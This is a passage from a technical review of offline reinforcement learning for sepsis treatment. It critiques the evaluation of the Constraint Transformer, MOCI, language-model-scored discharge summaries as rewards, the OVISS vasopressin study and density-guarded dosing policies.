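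An agent that copies the doctors' doses with small random errors would score about 50%, because the errors have nothing to do with survival and the closer half therefore contains about as many survivors as deaths. That is 15 points lower than the score for never giving the drug, even though the agent imitates the doctors almost perfectly.

The scores also do not depend on whether the drug works. Even if all 35 survivors who received it would have died without it, the agent that withholds it from everyone would still score 65%, because the score uses what happened under the doctors' treatment.

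Another problem with the definition is that Fang and colleagues sort patients by the signed difference between the two doses instead of its size, so a large error in one direction can rank ahead of an exact match.

Gottesman and colleagues had advised researchers to avoid measures that link survival to the gap between recommended and actual doses, and to ask clinicians to check the policy instead. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* found that the same confounding can also bias training against aggressive treatment. If an agent learned this bias, the confounding that made it treat too little would also improve its closeness score.

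None of this shows that the Constraint Transformer's score of 65.20% came entirely from low doses. Fang and colleagues could test this by including in their comparison a policy that never gives a vasopressor. If that policy also scored about 65%, we could not infer anything about the learned cost from the Constraint Transformer's score.

### A dose error that is too large

Fang and colleagues also measured the average gap between the agent's doses and the doctors' as a root mean squared error, which was 1.13 for vasopressors. They compared this with baselines that match the figures in *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which tested ten sepsis policies on MIMIC-III. In those figures, a policy of never giving the drug has an error of only 0.32.

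These numbers cannot all describe the same data. An agent's error cannot exceed the error of giving nothing plus the root mean square of the agent's doses. If no dose exceeds 0.11, the error is at most 0.32 + 0.11 = 0.43. Even a policy that always gave the highest dose level had an error of only 0.89 in Luo's test.

The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured doses differently. Luo and colleagues replaced each dose with the median of its level, which removes extreme values, and they used their own split of the patients. If Fang and colleagues used the original doses, a few recording errors could explain the difference. One false entry of 100 µg/kg/min among 10,000 steps would push the error of a no-drug policy above 1. A difference in units or a misprint is also possible. Until the two figures are on the same scale, the 1.13 is weak evidence of how closely the agent follows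 doctors, and the comparison with the baselines is not valid.

Even a valid comparison would not show much. In Luo's test, a neural network trained to imitate doctors had a vasopressor error of 0.31, barely lower than the 0.32 from never giving the drug. Doctors give no vasopressors at most time steps, so a policy can have a low error while failing every patient who needs them.

### The doubly robust estimate

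The Constraint Transformer did poorly on the doubly robust estimate, a standard form of off-policy evaluation. The estimate starts with a fitted model's prediction of a policy's value, then corrects it with importance weights. In theory, it gives the right answer if either the model or the weights are correct.

Luo and colleagues found that it was unreliable on sepsis records. They based their reward on NEWS2, an early-warning score calculated from vital signs, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They subtracted the rescaled score at each step and one more point if the patient died, so values closer to zero are better.

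| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Highest dose of both drugs | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |

The doctors' actual average was −4.39. The doubly robust method gave every policy in the table a far higher value, including the one that gives every patient the maximum dose of both drugs, which ranked above the policy that imitates doctors. Weighted importance sampling gave more plausible values but still ranked random doses above the doctors' own.

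Luo and colleagues attribute the method's unreliability to errors in both the weights and the value model. The weights depend on the probability that a doctor would choose each treatment, and the estimated probabilities were least accurate when they were small, which is when they affect the weights most. Recalibrating the probabilities made the largest weights even larger. With rewards based on survival or on SOFA and lactate, the value model's largest errors came where it predicted high values, but the NEWS2 reward used in the table did not show this pattern. The researchers recommend including policies such as random treatment as a check on the evaluation method.

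The Constraint Transformer's poor estimate is therefore weak evidence against it, and a good estimate would also have been weak evidence. The comparison with Luo's baselines is also flawed because Luo and colleagues calculated them with the NEWS2 reward, whereas Fang and colleagues based their reward on SOFA.

### Whether the "violating" records are unsafe

The method depends on the generated records showing unsafe treatment. An agent on a grid can earn more reward than the expert only by taking a route the expert avoided, but a hospital record can also have a high reward because the patient was less ill or recovered well.

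Suppose 100 patients receive the same dose. Half recover and earn a reward of 2, and half deteriorate and earn 0. If the researchers set the generative model's target reward to 2, it can produce records in which every patient recovers on that dose. Recovery then appears in all of the "violating" records but in only half of the doctors' records. The gradient therefore lowers the feasibility of recovery and raises the feasibility of deterioration, although the treatment is identical.

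The problem comes from applying the likelihood to whole records, which treats the patient's response as though the doctor had chosen it. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes this form of maximum entropy as a method for deterministic settings, where an action always has the same result. For settings where outcomes depend on chance, it describes a version based on *causal* entropy, which averages over those outcomes and applies the randomness only to the expert's choices.

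The reward falls as the SOFA score rises, and SOFA assigns more points to patients on a vasopressor, so a request for high reward may produce records with less of the drug than doctors gave. The feasibility function would then learn that giving too little is a violation. For some patients this would be a real safety rule, which neither the hand-written cost function nor GPT-4's included.

In principle, the method can correct a reward that discourages necessary treatment, as the earlier example of a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 60 shows. Starting norepinephrine lowered the SOFA-based reward by 0.6 in the first step. Based on that step alone, the likelihood predicts that doctors would treat only 35% of such patients. If they actually treat 90%, the best-fitting feasibility of withholding the drug is 0.06, so the cost of withholding it is 0.94.

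How well the Constraint Transformer infers safety constraints depends on how consistently doctors treat. Festor and colleagues found that doctors had left a pressure below 55 untreated in about 54% of cases. If the same were true of this patient group, the cost assigned to withholding treatment would be only 0.36. The CDT agent's maximum dose of 0.11 suggests that any rule against undertreatment was weak, or that the agent did not follow it.

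A direct check would be to compare the vasopressor doses in the generated records with those in the real ones. Another would be to mix the two sets and ask intensive care doctors to mark unsafe decisions without telling them which records were real. If they marked decisions as unsafe equally often in both sets, the label "violating" would have no clinical meaning.

Constraints that are right for the training data may not transfer to another hospital. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification* shows that a mismatch between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints much less reliable and lead to unsafe behaviour. The Constraint Transformer has such a mismatch from the start, because its violating examples come from a model of patients and its agent is meant for real patients.

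### When the experts give high doses

Fang and colleagues used the records of 14,313 patients as expert demonstrations and did not describe excluding those who died. The records therefore probably include mistakes and failed treatments. About 2% of physicians' vasopressor doses were above 0.75 µg/kg/min, so the method should learn that such high doses are permissible for some patients.

Unlike a fixed limit, the learned cost can allow a high dose for a patient in refractory shock and discourage it for others. In the three-dose example, a dose of 1.2 had a cost of 0.99 when doctors gave it to 2% of patients. In a sicker group with the same rewards, where doctors gave it to 40%, the cost would be 0.66. The cost can differ in this way only if the records contain enough information to tell the two groups apart.

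The agent did not use this flexibility and never gave a norepinephrine dose above 0.11. Morales and colleagues found that about three quarters of the MIMIC-IV patients they studied in septic shock reached at least 0.12 on the first day. A maximum of 0.11 is therefore far below what doctors treat as a limit, so it cannot be a rule correctly inferred from their behaviour. It more likely reflects the agent's own tendency towards low doses.

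Using only survivors' records as expert demonstrations, to exclude bad examples, would bring back confounding by indication. Suppose 1,000 patients receive low doses and 850 survive, while 50 receive very high doses and 20 survive. High doses make up 4.8% of the records but only 2.3% of the survivors' records. The filter would make high doses look more like constraint violations even if every one had been the right decision.

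Keeping all the records, on the other hand, makes a common mistake look like accepted practice. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can show what doctors avoid, but not whether they are right to avoid it. To find that out, researchers would need evidence from outside the records, such as trials, or at least clinicians' judgements on individual cases.

### Doctors who share limits but have different goals

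The Constraint Transformer also assumes that all doctors pursue the same reward, but they often do not. For example, the sepsis guideline allows both liberal and restrictive fluid strategies after the first 30 mL/kg.

Treating doctors with different preferences as one group can create a constraint that none of them follows. Suppose half of the doctors prefer fluids and the other half prefer vasopressors. Each doctor values the preferred treatment at 3 points, the other treatment at 0, and a compromise, a moderate amount of both, at 1.5. By the same exponential rule as before, doctors in both groups choose their preferred treatment 79% of the time and the compromise 17% of the time.

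A program that assumes all doctors share one reward, with equal weight on fluids and vasopressors, would rate all three options equally and predict that doctors choose the compromise a third of the time. Because they choose it only about half that often, the program would assign it a cost of 0.58, although nobody considers it unsafe.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, developed a method called MOCI for this situation. It assumes that there are K types of expert, each with their own reward weights, and one set C of forbidden states that they all avoid. The probability of a record ξ is

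P(ξ) = Σ πₖ × exp(wₖ · f(ξ)) / Z(C, wₖ), summed over the K types,

if ξ avoids every state in C, and zero otherwise. Here πₖ is the share of experts of type k, wₖ holds their reward weights, and f(ξ) is the record's total for each feature. Unlike the Constraint Transformer, MOCI does not need to know the reward in advance.

The records aren't labeled by type of expert, so the program alternates between two tasks. It first estimates how likely each record is to come from each type. It then uses these estimates to update the shares and the reward weights, and looks for states to forbid among those that no expert visited. It forbids whichever state raises the likelihood of the records most, and stops when the gain falls below a threshold.

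Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on a small grid with two types of simulated traveller, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. From ten unlabelled paths of each type, MOCI recovered the main preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked some ordinary squares that neither type had happened to visit. Such false constraints were more common with fewer recorded paths, and slightly more common on larger grids.

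On a grid of 25 squares, MOCI's error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert. If each square counts as either right or wrong, MOCI got less than one square wrong on average, while the earlier methods got about six and nine wrong. Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with only one type of expert, which shows how much of the improvement came from separating the experts.

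| Measure (average of 50 runs) | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Forbidden squares found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Marked squares that were really forbidden | 85.7% | 86.9% |

The difference in error is smaller than the uncertainty in either average, which is about 0.005. Modelling two types explained the travellers' paths slightly better but did little to improve the constraints. Most of MOCI's advantage over the earlier methods must therefore have another source, perhaps learning the reward weights or the rule for adding constraints. This was an easy case, because the water was forbidden to everyone and the paths were short. Separating experts might matter more when their goals lead them to very different treatments.

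Shah and colleagues have not applied MOCI to patient data. They suggest cancer treatment as a future use, since patients share limits on toxicity but differ in whether they prioritize longer survival or quality of life. A hospital would have to choose the number of types beforehand, and choosing too few could merge distinct approaches into one distorted reward.

The larger obstacle is that MOCI infers only absolute prohibitions, and only for states that never appear in the records. Doctors occasionally give almost any dose to some patient, so in a database like MIMIC-III, a single justified exception or mistyped dose would stop MOCI from marking that state as forbidden.

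## Learning treatment goals from clinical notes

Doctors' notes about the treatments they give are another possible source for a reward. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model score the discharge summaries of sepsis patients. They trained a reward on the scores, then trained an agent to choose fluid and vasopressor doses that maximise it. They call the method CN-PR, for Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards.

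### What notes add to the numbers

A database may show that a vasopressor infusion stopped at 2 pm but not why. The patient may have recovered, developed an irregular heartbeat or chosen comfort care, and a program given only the doses can't tell these apart. In *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues (2026) point out that clinicians often record the reasons for stopping a drug only in free text.

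*Extracting TNFi switching reasons and trajectories from real-world data* used GPT-4 to search clinical notes for the reasons behind 3,104 switches between TNF inhibitors, a group of drugs for inflammatory diseases. GPT-4 attributed 57% of the switches to lack of efficacy, 13.5% to adverse events and 11% to insurance or cost. Without the notes, inverse reinforcement learning might treat a switch made for cost as evidence that the doctor thought the new drug was better.

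Notes also describe how well a patient recovered. A reward based only on survival gives the same score to a patient who recovers fully and one who leaves hospital dependent on dialysis.

*MORE-CLEAR* (2025) adds clinical notes to the state, so its agent needs them whenever it recommends a dose. Tan and colleagues use notes only to build the reward, so their trained agent works from measurements alone.

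### From a discharge summary to a score

The summaries come from MIMIC-IV. Tan and colleagues kept the history of the present illness, the account of the hospital stay, and the diagnosis, condition, destination and instructions at discharge. They left out laboratory tables and imaging reports, and added the patient's dialysis status, initial SOFA score and length of stay in intensive care. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model from OpenAI, then scored each summary from 1 to 5 following written instructions.

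| Score | Course of the hospital stay |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a sudden or early collapse, with something that might have been changed |
| 2 | Death after a long or inevitable decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting harm, such as new dialysis, or a move to hospice care |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The model also rated each summary's relevance from 0 to 1, by how much information it contained about sepsis treatment. In the published example, a patient needed norepinephrine briefly, received two coronary stents and went home. The model gave a score of 4 and a relevance of 0.82. Its output listed the patient's chronic heart failure as the remaining limitation, which no choice of vasopressor dose would have removed.

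Much of the goal comes from the researchers' instructions, which rank every survivor above every patient who died and usually give new long-term dialysis a 3. The notes mainly supply the facts to which the model applies these rules. Hospital databases already hold some of those facts in coded form, including deaths, dialysis and discharge destination. None of Tan and colleagues' comparison rewards included dialysis or discharge destination, so the study does not show how much the text itself added.

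The ranking also reflects what researchers and doctors consider a good recovery, but a patient might weigh the outcomes differently. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) instead builds the objective from patients' preferences.

### From scores to a reward

The language model never compares two patients. It scores each summary separately, and a program then pairs patients with different scores and treats the one with the higher score as preferred. A neural network learns a reward r(s, a) for each four-hour step, based on 48 patient features and the levels of fluid and vasopressor given. A patient's total reward R is the sum over all steps. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two totals into a probability:

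P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

The simulated expert that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used to repair insulin rewards follows the same formula. For each pair in which A has the higher score, training reduces the loss

w × log(1 + e^(m − [R(A) − R(B)])), with w = Δ × η(A) × η(B) and m = m₀ + αΔ.

Here Δ is the difference between the two scores and η is a summary's relevance. The margin m is how much A's total should exceed B's, and it grows with Δ. Another term keeps the rewards small.

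Suppose A is the patient with the stents (score 4, relevance 0.82) and B is an invented patient who died after a long decline (score 2, relevance 0.90). If the network gives A a total of 1.5 and B a total of 0.5, the formula gives a 73% probability that A is preferred. The weight w is 2 × 0.82 × 0.90, or 1.48. With a margin of 1, the loss is 1.48 × log 2, or 1.02. If training widens the lead from 1 to 3, the loss falls to 0.19. A pair with scores of 5 and 4 and relevance ratings of 0.5 would have a weight of only 0.25.

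After training, patients with higher scores tended to have higher average rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Total rewards had a rank correlation of −0.57 with mortality. If few totals are tied, this means that the survivor had the higher total in about 96% of pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. This is remarkably high for a network that sees at most 72 hours of each stay, and it suggests that the reward is largely an estimate of how ill the patient is.

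That would make confounding by indication possible. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, the network rated higher doses of both treatments as worse. For patients with a score above 15, it rated moderate treatment above minimal treatment, so it had not learned to always favor less treatment.

Before training the agent, Tan and colleagues cut off the most extreme 1% of step rewards at each end and used tanh to squeeze the rest into the range from −1 to 1. This preserves the ranking of individual steps by reward but can reverse the ranking of patients by total reward. If patient A's two steps have raw rewards of 4 and −1 and patient B's have 1 and 1, A has the higher total, 3 to 2. After a plain tanh, B has the higher total, 1.52 to 0.24.

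### Testing the policy

Tan and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on 80% of the cohort's 25,370 intensive care stays. They used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that doctors rarely took. They used the same algorithm with three other rewards: survival alone, the SOFA and lactate formula, and the early-warning score NEWS2. They also included a policy that chose doses at random.

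For each policy, they measured the average distance between its doses and the doctors' doses, then used regression to relate that distance to patient outcomes. The regression adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of initial severity. The table shows the change in each outcome when the distance increases by one standard deviation.

| Outcome | CN-PR | Survival | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 | Random |
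|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of death in hospital | +0.48 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.31 | −0.01 |
| Days alive without organ support, first week | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | −0.49 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 | +5.1 | +5.4 | +6.5 | −4.2 |
| Fluid per step (mL) | +61 | +18 | +17 | +32 | +15 |
| Vasopressor per step (µg/kg) | +4.9 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +1.8 | +0.9 |

Patients whose treatment was closer to the CN-PR policy recovered faster and received less treatment. Closeness to this policy was linked to mortality about as strongly as closeness to the policy trained on the survival reward. The researchers then retrained the policies on data from 4,404 patients from Amsterdam and repeated the analysis. CN-PR again had the strongest links with recovery and treatment intensity.

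This evidence has much the same weakness as the closeness scores that Gottesman and colleagues criticised. The regression adjusts for how ill patients were at the start, but not for how their condition changed afterwards. Tan and colleagues describe the random policy's results as weak or inconsistent, yet patients whose treatment differed more from the random policy came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner, an effect more than half the size of the CN-PR effect. A likely explanation is that random doses average out near the middle of the range, so patients who need no treatment are far from the random policy. The distance therefore partly measures how much treatment a patient needed.

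The results for treatment intensity are close to circular. If a policy never gave a vasopressor, its distance from the doctors' vasopressor doses would equal the doses they gave, so distance would rise with dose regardless of how much the patients needed the drug. The steep increases for CN-PR therefore suggest that its policy recommends low doses, but they don't show that patients would do well on those doses.

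Treatment intensity is also the study's closest measure of dose safety, but it is an average and can hide a few very high doses. Tan and colleagues did not report maximum doses, sudden changes or how often the policy left low blood pressure untreated.

### Judging care when the outcome is known

Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) emphasise that doctors have to choose a treatment before they can see its consequences. But discharge summaries are complete only after the stay, as Noroozizadeh and Weiss (2026) note in *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs*, so whoever writes or scores one already knows how the patient fared.

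Knowing how a case ended changes how people judge the decisions made in it. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors to grade decisions in six invented cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the ending. In both, the trainee failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25, below the Dutch pass mark of 6, when the patient came to harm.

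Language models can show the same bias more strongly. In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested GPT-4 on pairs of medical scenarios. According to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, GPT-4 rated a treatment as inappropriate in 85% of cases when the outcome was bad and in none when it was good. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* reports that hindsight bias persisted in newer reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google.

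In CN-PR, even an unbiased model would score by outcome, because it is instructed to. This is defensible, since a reward in reinforcement learning is meant to measure results. A reckless dose that happens to work gets a high score for one patient, but over many similar patients the failures should lower the average. Confounding by indication weakens this argument. CN-PR is therefore better understood as a more detailed outcome reward, rather than a record of which decisions doctors thought were right.

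The scores also cover the whole hospital stay, but the agent learns from at most 72 hours of it. If a patient recovers from shock but catches a second infection on day ten, the lower score counts against every dose from the first three days. Distinguishing between the two kinds of death causes a similar problem. A patient with an overwhelming infection who dies within a day will often get a 1, and a patient with advanced cancer who dies after two weeks of organ support will usually get a 2, even if both received the right doses.

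Scoring each decision on what was known at the time would require dated notes. Tan and colleagues suggest using notes written during the stay. Noroozizadeh and Weiss use language models to attach times to the findings in sepsis case reports, and their method could serve the same purpose. A simpler check would be to remove the ending from a sample of summaries, rescore them and measure how much the scores change.

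### Wording and reading errors

A summary also reflects its author's habits. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models invented cases with identical vital signs and test results, but changed the tone of some sentences. One version said a patient "is insisting" that his pain is severe, while the neutral version just reported the pain. All nine models favoured less aggressive treatment after reading stigmatising language, and a single such sentence was enough to alter their decisions. The study tested treatment choices, not scores for past care, so the effect on CN-PR is uncertain. If the scores respond in the same way, two patients with the same clinical course could receive different scores because one doctor wrote less kindly.

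Tan and colleagues checked the model's scoring by having three clinicians from the research team score 150 summaries on the same scale. The model's score exactly matched a clinician's in 72% of comparisons, and two clinicians matched each other in 74%. Nearly all the differences were one point. Exact agreement on relevance was only 49% between model and clinician and 52% between clinicians, so the weights in the training loss are much less certain than the scores.

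High agreement shows that the model applies the scale much as doctors do, but it cannot reveal hindsight bias, because the clinicians also knew the outcomes. The clinicians also did not review the doses the finished policy recommended.

Extracting particular events from notes may be harder than giving an overall score. Healthcare Purchasing News' *LLM Accurately Extracted Presenting Signs and Symptoms of Sepsis* describes a test in which a language model found about 70% of what a physician had identified, and about 32% of the signs and symptoms it reported were wrong. A reward based on side effects mentioned in passing would need more accurate extraction.

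### A ranking with no dose limits

The learned reward contains no maximum dose. The network receives the vasopressor dose as one of five levels, and the highest level covers everything above 40.06 µg/kg in four hours, or a steady 0.17 µg/kg/min. Many patients in septic shock need more than that on their first day. Doses of 0.2 and 2.0 µg/kg/min fall in the same level, so the network must give them the same reward in the same state, however it is trained. It can assign a lower reward to the highest level than to the others, but a large enough gain at later steps can outweigh that difference.

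The reward also doesn't limit how quickly the dose changes, because the previous dose is not among the 48 features. Suppose a patient's measurements stay the same for four steps. Alternating between no vasopressor and the highest level changes the dose abruptly three times, but it earns exactly the same total reward as two steps without the drug followed by two at the highest level, which changes the dose only once.

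A description of a dangerous dose in the notes might not affect the reward. If two patients recover well and both score 5, the program never pairs them, even if one patient's summary describes a collapse after a doctor stopped norepinephrine too quickly. The language model writes a short justification for each score, which could mention such an event, but the training uses only the scores. If the network learned a very large penalty for a rare action, the cut-off at the most extreme 1% would shrink it. Limiting doses or dose changes would require a separate rule that restricts the agent's choices.

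## Restricting the choices a treatment agent may make

Designers can restrict an agent's choices regardless of the reward it learns from. Removing dangerous options reduces the harm that an error in the reward can cause. Some restrictions exclude treatments that doctors rarely gave, while others allow only a single decision or small changes from the current treatment.

### Excluding rare treatments

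*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a tension in learning from records. A policy that imitates doctors stays close to the evidence but ignores outcomes, while a policy that maximises estimated value drifts toward treatments that the records cannot verify. A common compromise is batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) describes as a way to avoid assigning values to actions that are absent from the data. In the version for a fixed list of actions, the program estimates μ(a | s), the probability that doctors choose action a in state s. It permits an action only if

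μ(a | s) / (highest μ in state s) > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the designer sets.

Suppose doctors treat 60% of the patients in some state with 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, 30% with 0.2, 9% with no vasopressor and 1% with 1.2. With τ = 0.3, the agent may choose only 0.1 or 0.2, because doctors choose no vasopressor only 0.15 times as often as 0.1, and 1.2 only 0.02 times as often. The program applies the same limit when it calculates training targets, so an overestimated value for 1.2 cannot spread to earlier steps. Unlike the AI Clinician's fixed cut-off of five observations, this threshold requires more observations in a common state than in a rare one.

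The 2026 system restricts the choice after training instead. A language model trained to imitate doctors proposes some of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and a separate network picks the one with the highest estimated long-term value. The number of proposals determines how strict the restriction is, from copying doctors with one proposal to no restriction with all 25.

### One decision about one drug

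Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) narrowed the choice much further in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, known as the OVISS study. For patients already on norepinephrine, the agent decides each hour only whether to start vasopressin, a hormone that also narrows blood vessels.

This agent cannot recommend an excessive dose of norepinephrine or fluid, stop a drug suddenly, or jump between dose levels. It also doesn't choose the dose of vasopressin or when to stop it. It can still start vasopressin too early or too late, give it to a patient who doesn't need it, or withhold it from one who does.

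The team trained the agent on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on data from 628 others at the same hospitals. They validated it externally on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals. The state includes 14 measurements that the program updates every hour, among them blood pressure, lactate and the current norepinephrine dose. A review by intensive care doctors, The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, lists the points that make up the reward.

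| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient survives the hour | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| MAP below 65 mmHg rises to at least 65 within four hours | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
| Patient dies | −20, in the final hour |

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, warn that the small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. Under the SOFA reward, for example, if a patient's score drops by one point and stays there, the drop falls within "the next six hours" at six consecutive steps, so the agent earns 18 points for it.

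Unless the program adds points for the hours after recovery, the hourly survival points favour a long illness over a quick recovery. This is because a record ends when the patient recovers from shock, leaves intensive care or reaches 120 hours. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a patient who recovers after 24 hours earns about 21 points for survival, while one who stays in shock and dies at hour 120 earns about 64, even after the penalty.

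The reward also favours vasopressin directly. Vasopressin lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, which earns a point. That reduction may also lower the SOFA score, since the original score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. The learned rule can therefore earn points just by switching a patient from norepinephrine to vasopressin, which may partly explain why it recommended vasopressin for nearly everyone in the external data.

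| At the start of vasopressin | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |

A narrow question therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent stays close to clinical practice. The Bottom Line points out that the training algorithm could, without penalty, select an action that doctors had never taken in a given state.

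### Why the odds ratio of 0.81 is not a trial result

The odds of death in hospital were lower when a patient's treatment in a given hour matched the rule (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition.

CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* describes this as a 19% reduction in the odds compared with usual care, but every patient in the study received usual care. The study compared care that happened to match the rule with care that did not. Doctors never gave vasopressin to more than 5,600 patients for whom the rule recommended it, so nobody observed how those patients would have fared with it.

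Doctors chose the treatments in OVISS, so patients who received vasopressin early may have differed from the others in ways that nobody recorded. In a randomised trial, such differences would arise only by chance. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, and their data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. They calculated that a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it was linked to both treatment and death by a ratio of 1.46. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would make the result statistically insignificant.

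The result also depended on design choices, and was no longer significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. The rule did better than three simple ones, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, but Murray and colleagues think these start it too late to be useful comparisons and suggest a threshold of 0.25 instead. To check for bias, the researchers also tested a rule of always starting vasopressin two hours after shock began. Its odds ratio was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30), so starting early for everyone showed no benefit.

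A smaller study shows how adherence to a rule can reflect how sick patients are. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined a hospital protocol that called for vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Mortality was 31% when doctors followed the protocol and 53% when they did not. The published counts imply that about 63 of the 98 patients whose doctors followed the protocol never needed that dose of norepinephrine, whereas 38 of the other 57 did. The difference in mortality was still large after adjusting for severity, but de Nadal cautions that confounding by indication may remain.

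A randomised trial has since tested starting vasopressin earlier. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between having nurses start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 µg/kg/min and having them wait until it reached 0.4. The earlier start did not improve survival or recovery among the 3,959 patients, according to *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (Quotidiano Sanità, 2026).

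The planners had expected 2,050 patients to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. An odds ratio of 0.81 over the whole stay would mean a fall to about 28.5%. The trial was nearly twice the planned size, so it had a good chance of detecting that fall. It compared two fixed thresholds, so the OVISS rule could still help by choosing the right moment for each patient. But the result makes it much less likely that patients would benefit simply from getting vasopressin sooner.

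### Keeping patients and doses within the records

An agent that chooses doses on a continuous scale needs another kind of restriction. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes one for fluids and vasopressors, built from 18,923 MIMIC-III stays. The method represents each four-hour step as a point whose 15 coordinates are 13 patient features and two doses. A program called the guardian estimates how densely the recorded points lie around any given point. It sets a density threshold so that a chosen share of the recorded points, say 5%, falls below it, and any point below the threshold counts as unsupported.

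Each unsupported point adds 1 to a cost, and constrained training keeps the expected total under a limit. Yan and colleagues also wrote costs by hand for blood oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL/kg per hour, each with its own limit. Like the occupancy penalty in the insulin experiments, the guardian covers the patient's condition as well as the dose.

Yan and colleagues trained one agent with the physiological costs but without the guardian. Its fluid dose changed by an average of about 49 litres from one step to the next, compared with 647 mL with the guardian and 648 mL for doctors. These figures assume that the doses were reported in millilitres, as the doctors' average suggests. The physiological costs could not prevent the absurd doses because the simulator predicted what would happen next from the most similar recorded cases, however much they differed from the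 case being simulated. For a dose of 50 litres, those cases might be patients who had received several litres and done reasonably well.

The density threshold can also exclude a standard treatment because the patient is unusual. Suppose one condition is 100 times as common as another. A dose that doctors gave to 2% of patients with the common condition has twice the density of a dose that they gave to everyone with the rare one. A threshold between these densities would allow the unusual dose and exclude the standard one. BCQ avoids this by comparing treatments within a single state.

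Blood pressure is missing from both the hand-written costs and the 13 features, so the agent cannot respond to a low reading. The features also omit the previous vasopressor dose, so the guardian cannot detect a sudden change in dose.

### What the guarantees assume

Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method keeps patients in the supported region for a set number of steps and keeps the physiological costs within their limits. Those costs cover only oxygen and urine output, so a policy could meet the guarantee while leaving blood pressure dangerously low.

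Yan and colleagues assume in their proofs that the data density never falls below some minimum within the supported region, which they call a strong assumption. They also assume that the probabilities of what happens next change smoothly with the patient's condition and treatment. Their main theorem covers a boundary defined by a polynomial, but their experiments used the density estimate because it was easier to compute.

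The theorem's bound also differs from the one derived in its proof. If N is the number of recorded points and d is a safety margin in the threshold, the theorem limits the chance of a faulty boundary to exp(−2N²d), but the proof limits it to exp(−2Nd²). With a margin of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's formula requires 13 points and the proof's requires about 15,000. Only the proof's formula follows from the inequality it uses, and that inequality assumes independent points. Steps from the same patient are not independent, and the training set had only about 11,000 stays.

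Another part of the guarantee limits the error in the predicted value of a policy. The limit is proportional to

h^ζ + √(log(1/δ) / (N × h²⁸)),

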